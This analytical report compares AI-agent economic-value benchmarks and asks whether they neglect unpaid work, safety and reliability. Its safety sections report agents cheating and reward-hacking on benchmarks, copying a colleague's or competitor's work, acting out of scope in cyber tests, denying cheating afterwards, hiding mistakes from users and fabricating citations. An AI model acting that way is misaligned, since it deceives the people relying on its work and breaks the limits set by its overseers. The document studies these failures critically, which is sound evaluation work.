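Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains that follow an expert's reasoning. An agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so finding the right number by a wrong method earns nothing. The task score is the weighted share of chains the agent completes. This rule is stricter than ordinary partial credit but more lenient than requiring the agent to meet every criterion in the task.

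Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 45.9% on the main set, the highest of the 36 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scored 42.7% and cost about a fifth as much to run. No model outside Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 19%. The results predate the stronger models released later in 2026.

Li and colleagues contrast GPT-5.4's 38.9% on JobBench with its 83.0% on GDPval and conclude that agents fall short at the work experts most want done. Most of that gap probably comes from difficulty rather than workers' preferences. On an easier set of tasks, which covers the same 35 occupations but has fewer conflicting files and requires no web search, scores were 26 to 31 points higher. A similar gain would put GPT-5.4 at about 65–70%. To isolate the effect of preference, researchers would need equally difficult tasks that workers want to keep doing themselves.

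JobBench's selection is also more like GDPval's than the criticism suggests. It too ranks candidates by total wages, which favors a large, well-paid occupation over a small, poorly paid one whose workers want help just as much. An average just above 3 indicates only a weak preference, and it can hide disagreement between workers who want to hand over a duty and others who enjoy it.

Workers can still be replaced when an agent takes over only the duties they want to delegate. If four employees each hand over ten hours of a 40-hour week to an agent, their employer could let them use the time for better work or could dismiss one of them. JobBench's occupations include data entry clerks, and an agent that took over all the data entry they disliked might leave little of the job. Li and colleagues warn against using their scores to decide whether AI can replace workers.

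### Work people would rather keep

A test of capability has to include work that people don't want to give up. Employers choose what to automate, and they may automate a duty because it is expensive, whatever the staff think of it. If benchmarks covered only duties that workers dislike, illustrators or counsellors might not learn that AI could do the parts of their job they value until they lost work to it.

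Wan and colleagues make a related argument about tests based on records of how people already use AI. They write that "AI should be evaluated for all work use cases", partly because organisations can learn from the results where a new use has become practical. About 79% of the tasks on which they predict large time savings have little recorded use of Claude, so a test limited to existing use would miss most of them. A test limited to existing preferences would similarly miss some tasks, especially as preferences may change once people see what a model can do.

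This reply justifies measuring all kinds of work, but not developing agents for all of it. JobBench's approach is more useful for deciding what to build. A broad benchmark could serve both purposes by publishing each duty's preference rating next to agents' score on it. Readers could then see whether models are improving faster at work people want to delegate or at work they want to keep.

Li and colleagues looked for such a pattern in where researchers and companies direct their efforts. They matched AI start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator and research papers on agents to the 35 occupations. Both focused somewhat more on occupations in which agents scored poorly, with correlations of −0.34 for start-ups and −0.15 for papers. With only 35 occupations, the correlation for papers could easily have arisen by chance, and the one for start-ups is borderline. Workers in all 35 occupations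 want help, so the comparison can't show whether developers neglect what workers want.

### Unpaid work and public goods

Even a test of every occupation in O*NET would leave out unpaid work, because the database describes paid jobs. A parent who spends an evening applying for a disabled child's benefits produces much the same document as a paid adviser, but only the adviser's work counts towards a wage bill. Managing an elderly relative's appointments and keeping a charity's accounts as a volunteer are left out for the same reason. Much of this work is paperwork that agents could do, so the omission doesn't come from a technical limit.

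*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that GDP measures what a market economy produces, not how well people live. In its account, advanced AI could greatly raise measured output while concentrating ownership and harming public debate, or similar abilities could be used to shorten working hours and improve health and education. A test that takes its weights from wages or prices has the same limitation as GDP, though the paper is not about benchmarks.

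GDPval and GDPx also fail to capture the full value of public goods, which benefit many people whether or not they pay. GDPval includes government work, but its pricing method values a food-safety warning that takes an official five hours at $40 an hour at $200, whether it prevents one illness or a thousand. GDPx leaves government out because it follows expected AI revenue.

SWE-bench, an older kind of benchmark, counts some unpaid work, though only in programming. Many of the public code projects it draws on rely partly on volunteers, and a fix to one of them can help thousands of users without anyone paying for it. SWE-bench counts that fix like any other, whereas a test weighted by market price would give it no value.

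Benchmark makers could price unpaid work at the wage of someone who does it for a living. Two hours on a benefit application at $20 an hour would be worth $40. This would bring the work into the test, but it would carry over the low pay of care and clerical jobs and ignore what the benefit is worth to the family. Surveys of how people spend their time might be a better starting point, because they record both paid and unpaid hours. A test that sampled tasks from those hours would include the parent's application without anyone first having to price it.

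## Whether safety and reliability receive less attention

Most economic-value benchmarks also don't measure how an agent behaves while it works. This has raised the concern that they crowd out safety, which can mean that value scores don't record unsafe conduct, that safety gets a smaller share of the headlines, or that developers do less safety testing. There is strong evidence that the scores don't record unsafe conduct. Launch posts give safety less space than capability, but there is no good evidence that safety's share has fallen. Safety testing appears to have grown in 2026, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic.

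### Safety criteria in tests of work

Koc and colleagues compared their test, ShellBench, with 26 other agent benchmarks. They list seven as tests of professional work: TheAgentCompany, OfficeBench, GDPval, APEX-Agents, AutomationBench, Workspace-Bench and MKA. Of these seven, only AutomationBench has a safety component. Of the other 20 benchmarks, including ShellBench, 14 have safety criteria.

The contrast depends partly on how the benchmarks are classified. Several of the 14 benchmarks are in the comparison because they test safety, and some of those use office work. OpenAgentSafety has 356 workplace tasks, some with malicious users, and HANDBOOK.md checks whether agents follow standing policies in 65 professional tasks. These safety tests are separate from the tests that produce the well-known value scores.

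Unsafe work can still lower a score on a test without safety criteria. A GDPval grader who sees a dangerous recommendation in a report can prefer the human's version. But the grader sees only the finished file, and wouldn't know if the agent had emailed a client's records to the wrong person while preparing it.

An incomplete success measure can favour harmful behaviour. *OpenSec* (2026) tests how agents respond to simulated cyberattacks. Agents can take containment action, which means cutting off a machine or account that an attacker may control. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek did this in all 40 episodes, with false positive rates of 90–97%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it in 85%, with a false positive rate of 72%. A score that counted only containment would rank Claude last, although it disrupted fewer innocent users.

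Adding safety criteria to a rubric solves only part of the problem if the benchmark combines them with other criteria into a single pass-or-fail grade. In ShellBench, 381 of the 721 criteria concern safety. In one task, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but must not disclose the entry in its reply. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so the pass rate doesn't distinguish a privacy breach from a minor omission. In a task about choosing a restaurant, 522 of 531 attempts found the right venue, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the files they had used. They got the same grade as an attempt that sent the guests to a closed restaurant. Publishing a separate safety score alongside the pass rate would be more informative.

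### Cheating rates

An agent that cheats successfully can raise its value score. Mazeika told IT Brew that the Center for AI Safety first noticed cheating on the Remote Labor Index, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*).

Two projects now measure cheating directly. One is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. One of its tests measures how often agents reward-hack. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan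 also does private evaluations for AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and publishes the results.

Gray Swan argues that even a low rate matters because agents get many chances to cheat in ordinary work. If an agent cheats at a rate r on each of n independent opportunities, the chance that it cheats at least once is:

chance of cheating at least once = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Over 50 opportunities, an agent that misbehaves 0.8% of the time has a 33% chance of doing so at least once, and one that misbehaves 4.1% of the time has an 88% chance. Real work may offer fewer temptations than a test designed to provide them, so these figures illustrate the argument but don't predict how agents will behave in an office.

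*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) reports much higher rates. Most of its test environments combine a difficult assignment with a planted clue that leads to a way of cheating. In the knowledge-work category, the agent prepares a client deliverable that must pass a quality review. Logs from earlier reviews include the location of a competitor's deliverable. The benchmark counts reading or copying that deliverable as cheating, but not merely noticing the clue.

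The table compares four models' cheating rates with their scores on GDPx, SemiAnalysis's test of high-value work.

| Model | GDPx score at launch | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, knowledge work | Gray Swan's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | 11% | 0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | 47% | 55% | Below 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | 46% | 100% | Not reported |
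| Grok 4.7 | 3.9% | 78% | 55% | 50.9% |

Of the four models, the best at valuable work cheated least and the worst cheated most, so these results don't suggest that capable agents have to be dishonest. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern, and Phan and colleagues found the opposite trend over time. On matched tasks, earlier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than later ones, even when they found an opportunity. A buyer also couldn't tell from the GDPx scores that Fable 5.1 took the competitor's file every time while Opus 5.5 never did.

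Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra's rate is 47% on CheatBench but below 10% on Gray Swan's test. Phan and colleagues also sharply reduced cheating on a chess task by changing one sentence of the prompt. The original sentence asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, and the new one asked them to demonstrate their ability against other players.

A sceptic could object that an employee who opens a file in a shared folder isn't necessarily cheating. Phan and colleagues reply that many rules of honest work are implied. An interviewer doesn't have to list every way of cheating, and a test that listed them would instead measure whether the agent follows instructions. This reply is convincing for tasks framed as interviews but weaker for knowledge-work tasks, where the agent's employer might want it to read whatever is available. Even then, most firms would consider copying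 a competitor's work a serious matter.

This objection hardly applies to one of their examples. Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for an assessment of its abilities, and seven of its designs had been rejected. It wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted work, then opened the colleague's file in its next command.

The UK's AI Security Institute defined cheating more narrowly in its cybersecurity tests, as an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it.

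Employers can reduce cheating with an explicit instruction, but not reliably. When Phan and colleagues told agents "Don't cheat!" or asked them to do their own work, cheating often fell substantially but didn't stop. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to do its own work.

### GDPx's alignment tasks and safety filters

Alignment is one of the 11 domains GDPx tests. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of the 200 cybersecurity trials (98%) in the alignment tests. The figure comes from a news report that doesn't identify the rules or the severity of the violations. The violations could range from using a forbidden command to attacking a system outside the task, so the figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are.

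The overall GDPx score would hide even very poor conduct in this domain. Under30CEO reports that every domain has equal weight, so alignment makes up one-eleventh of the total. An agent that scored zero in alignment but averaged 13.2% in the other ten domains would match Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 12.0%.

Safety measures can also lower a value score. Developers use filters to block requests that might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. A blocked task produces no deliverable, so it counts as a failure even if the model could have done the work. Suppose a model could complete 30% of the biology tasks, but its filter blocks half of those. Its biology score would fall to 15%, and its average across 11 domains would fall by 1.4 points, more than the 1.1-point gap between first and second place when GDPx was released.

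Kan and colleagues say that filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they also publish a ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three domains in which filters sometimes intervene. Tamindir reports that GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first in that ranking.

With equal weights, an overall score is the average of the 11 domain scores, so Opus's scores add up to 132.0 and Astra's to 105.6. Astra leads on the eight remaining domains, so Opus must have been ahead by more than 26.4 points in total on the three that were removed, an average of nearly 9 per domain. Astra's filters may have blocked more work, or Opus may have been better at it. Removing the domains can't distinguish these explanations, because it discards real differences in skill along with the effects of the filters. Running each model with its filters on and off would separate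 the two.

Kan and colleagues think weaker filters probably explain why Gemini 4 Carbon did best in biology. They also rate Meta's Muse Wonder Full as the best available model for cybersecurity, and use it to show why buyers should consider filters when choosing a model. When a drug company makes a legitimate request, GDPx rightly counts a refusal as a failure. But the same filter may stop someone else from making a weapon, and GDPx doesn't measure that benefit. A developer could therefore improve its ranking by loosening its filters.

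### Rare harm behind an average

Experts' ratings imply that about 1.8% of GPT-5's GDPval deliverables were catastrophic failures. If a firm used GPT-5's work without review, it would save about $360 per task. Errors would cancel this saving if each catastrophic deliverable cost:

break-even cost = saving per task / share of catastrophic deliverables = $360 / 0.018 = $20,000

A dangerous error in a care plan or a contract could easily cost more than that, while an insulting email might cost far less. The calculation also assumes that the firm can use all the other deliverables, but many of GPT-5's were bad without being catastrophic.

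A higher average score doesn't guarantee a lower rate of catastrophic errors. Suppose one agent wins or ties 85% of its comparisons but makes a catastrophic error on 2% of tasks, while another wins or ties 80% and makes such an error on 0.2%. If each error costs $50,000, the expected cost per task is $1,000 for the first agent and $100 for the second. If using either agent saves the firm $360 per task before those costs, the firm loses $640 per task with the first agent and gains $260 with the second.

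The $20,000 figure also leaves out human errors, for which GDPval has no comparable rate. Only the additional errors should count against the model:

break-even cost = saving per task / (model's error rate − human's error rate)

If professionals made a catastrophic error in 1% of deliverables, the break-even cost would rise to about $45,000. If they made such errors as often as GPT-5, replacing them with the model would not increase the number of catastrophic errors. Newer models may also make fewer such errors than GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

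Most value benchmarks are too small to measure such rare failures. If reviewers find no catastrophic errors in n independent deliverables, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 220 public GDPval tasks, that upper limit is about 1.4%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 deliverables and find no catastrophic errors. Tests that concentrate on high-risk situations can find dangerous behaviour with fewer tasks, but the failure rate they find doesn't apply to ordinary work.

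### Reliability over repeated runs

An agent's average success rate also doesn't show whether it can do the same task correctly every time. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50%, but if they attempt each task 20 times, the first gets half the tasks right every time, while the second has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a given task right all 20 times.

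*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test of 507 business tasks in which each agent attempts every task 20 times. If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, its reliability over k attempts is estimated as:

success on all k attempts = average over tasks of (c / n)^k

GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 attempts at 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but its estimated reliability is 11.75%. The estimate is higher because tasks with some failures also count toward it. For example, a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts contributes 0.95^20, or 0.36.

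| Model | Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts | Estimated success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Kimi K3 solved more tasks at least once than any other model, but it would be a poor choice for running payroll unsupervised. In a real business, a failed attempt might leave incorrect records, and running the agent again wouldn't necessarily correct them.

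GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent. It succeeded on 58.3% of single attempts, and on all 20 attempts for an estimated 46.9% of tasks. It ranked fifth on single attempts but second on reliability, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%, so a buyer who looked only at the single-attempt ranking could have overlooked it.

Agents can also be reliable at one kind of decision and unreliable at another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) divides its analytical tasks into groups labelled "go", "divert" and "stop", and requires every decision in a task to be correct. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of the 48 "go" tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% on all three. It was less consistent on the "stop" tasks than on the "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. Inconsistency about stopping is probably more dangerous if the agent can spend money or change records.

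An agent can be consistent without being safe or competent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates tasks that an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. An agent is consistent on the tasks it never solves, and an agent that leaks a private record on every attempt is consistent too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also considers whether the agent takes similar steps each time and whether its costs are stable. An agent's work is harder to audit when its steps vary, even if the results are correct.

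Researchers are clearly paying attention to reliability. These four papers appeared between February and October 2026, and one of the value benchmarks, APEX-Agents, reports success over eight attempts. But headline scores such as GDPval's win rate and the Remote Labor Index's automation rate are averages that don't measure how often an agent repeats a success.

### Safety's share of the headlines

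The five OpenAI launch posts compared earlier all open with capability results, and only the GPT-6 Astra post also includes a safety result in its opening. This supports the claim that safety gets less prominence than capability, though only for one company.

The posts don't show that safety's share has fallen or that value benchmarks reduced it. Neither of the two posts from 2025 had a safety result in the opening, while one of the three from 2026 did. GDPval replaced coding contests and exams, not a safety result, at the top of the GPT-5.2 post. The GPT-6 Astra post left out GDPval and moved safety forward, which is consistent with the two competing for space, but the Hugging Face break-in is a better explanation.

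News coverage in late 2026 gave safety considerable attention, mostly because of incidents. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes six reports that OpenAI published in September. In some cases, models hid their mistakes from users or uploaded files to the internet to create citations. A customer would want to know about such conduct, but a score for the finished document could miss it.

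OpenAI warned that the six reports describe individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Buyers therefore can't use the reports to rank models, as they can with value scores such as results on Agents' Last Exam. Gray Swan's cheating rates are easier to compare, and if developers start to quote them, safety could appear more regularly in launch coverage.

### Whether safety testing has shrunk

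A count of the safety tests in successive system cards, adjusted for changes in what each test covers, would be the most direct evidence of a decline. Audits of what developers disclose are a partial substitute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) examined how seven developers try to bring out a model's full abilities when testing for dangerous ones. It recorded "No tests reported" for three of them.

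The Future of Life Institute's November audit, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), covered which risks developers tested for, which benchmarks they used and whether they ran the final tests on the version they released. The two audits covered different questions and were only four months apart, so they can't establish a trend. They show that disclosure varied widely between developers, and a developer that had reported no tests could not later report fewer. Audits of this kind also measure the testing that companies report, which may be more or less than the testing they do.

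OpenAI reports that its documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. It attributes the increase to new hires and to existing researchers moving into the field. If other work were displacing safety, one would expect existing researchers to move out of the field instead.

The 77% figure doesn't show how much safety's share of research changed. Suppose safety took up 10% of research time in January. If total research time also grew by 77%, the share would still be 10%. If it grew by 40%, the share would be 12.6%. A large research area can have the biggest absolute increase while growing more slowly than the others. The figure also covers research time, and testing models before release is only one part of that.

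Safety has also taken up more computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and introduced new monitoring. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems.

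OpenAI and Anthropic both added tests after their existing ones missed serious problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, so OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. After an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. One test it added is a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up, in which the agent can't succeed without going beyond what is permitted.

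These accounts are good evidence that the two companies expanded their testing, but they also show that the earlier testing was inadequate. OpenAI says its safety work grew faster after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests it was responding to failures more than anticipating them.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he believed AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson's statement and argues that OpenAI's problems are cultural. CNA notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them. A company can increase its safety staff and still act carelessly, so this criticism is compatible with the 77% figure. Robinson knew the company's safety reporting well, which makes his judgment about its adequacy more credible than an outsider's, but he did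 not claim that the amount of testing had fallen.

There is much less evidence about other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their safety work than most, and OpenAI was under unusual pressure after July. A company with no public incident might have expanded its capability testing without expanding its safety testing.

### What would show displacement

Even if safety testing had declined, that wouldn't show that economic-value benchmarks caused the decline. The benchmarks displaced safety work only if developers would have done more of it without them. A developer might cut safety work because it is short of money or because a competitor is about to release a model, whatever benchmarks it uses.

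Better evidence would come from comparing developers that started to feature value benchmarks with similar developers that didn't:

estimated displacement = change in safety's share at adopters − change at non-adopters

Safety's share could be measured as its proportion of evaluation staff, computing power or results in launch posts. If it fell from 20% to 15% at developers that adopted these benchmarks and from 20% to 18% at others, the estimated effect of adoption would be −3 percentage points. Researchers would need figures from well before September 2025, when GDPval appeared, to check that the two groups had followed similar trends. Finding a comparison group would be difficult because there are few leading developers and the most prominent have already adopted these benchmarks. The July 2026 incident would also distort the result, because it affected OpenAI more than its competitors.

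Internal records could be more convincing than a statistical comparison. They might show that managers moved staff from a safety evaluation to a value benchmark, or postponed a safety test to have a GDPval result ready for a launch. OpenAI's account of researchers moving into safety is evidence against such a shift at one company in 2026.

Value scores could also weaken safety without taking time or money away from it. Filters lower GDPx scores, so a developer that cares about its ranking has a reason to relax them. Researchers could look for this by sending the same borderline biology and cybersecurity requests to each new model and recording how many it blocks. The requests would need to include both harmless and dangerous ones, because a filter might block fewer requests only because it had become more accurate. If more of the dangerous requests got through after the developer began to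 promote its GDPx results, that would suggest that pursuing a higher score had weakened the filter.
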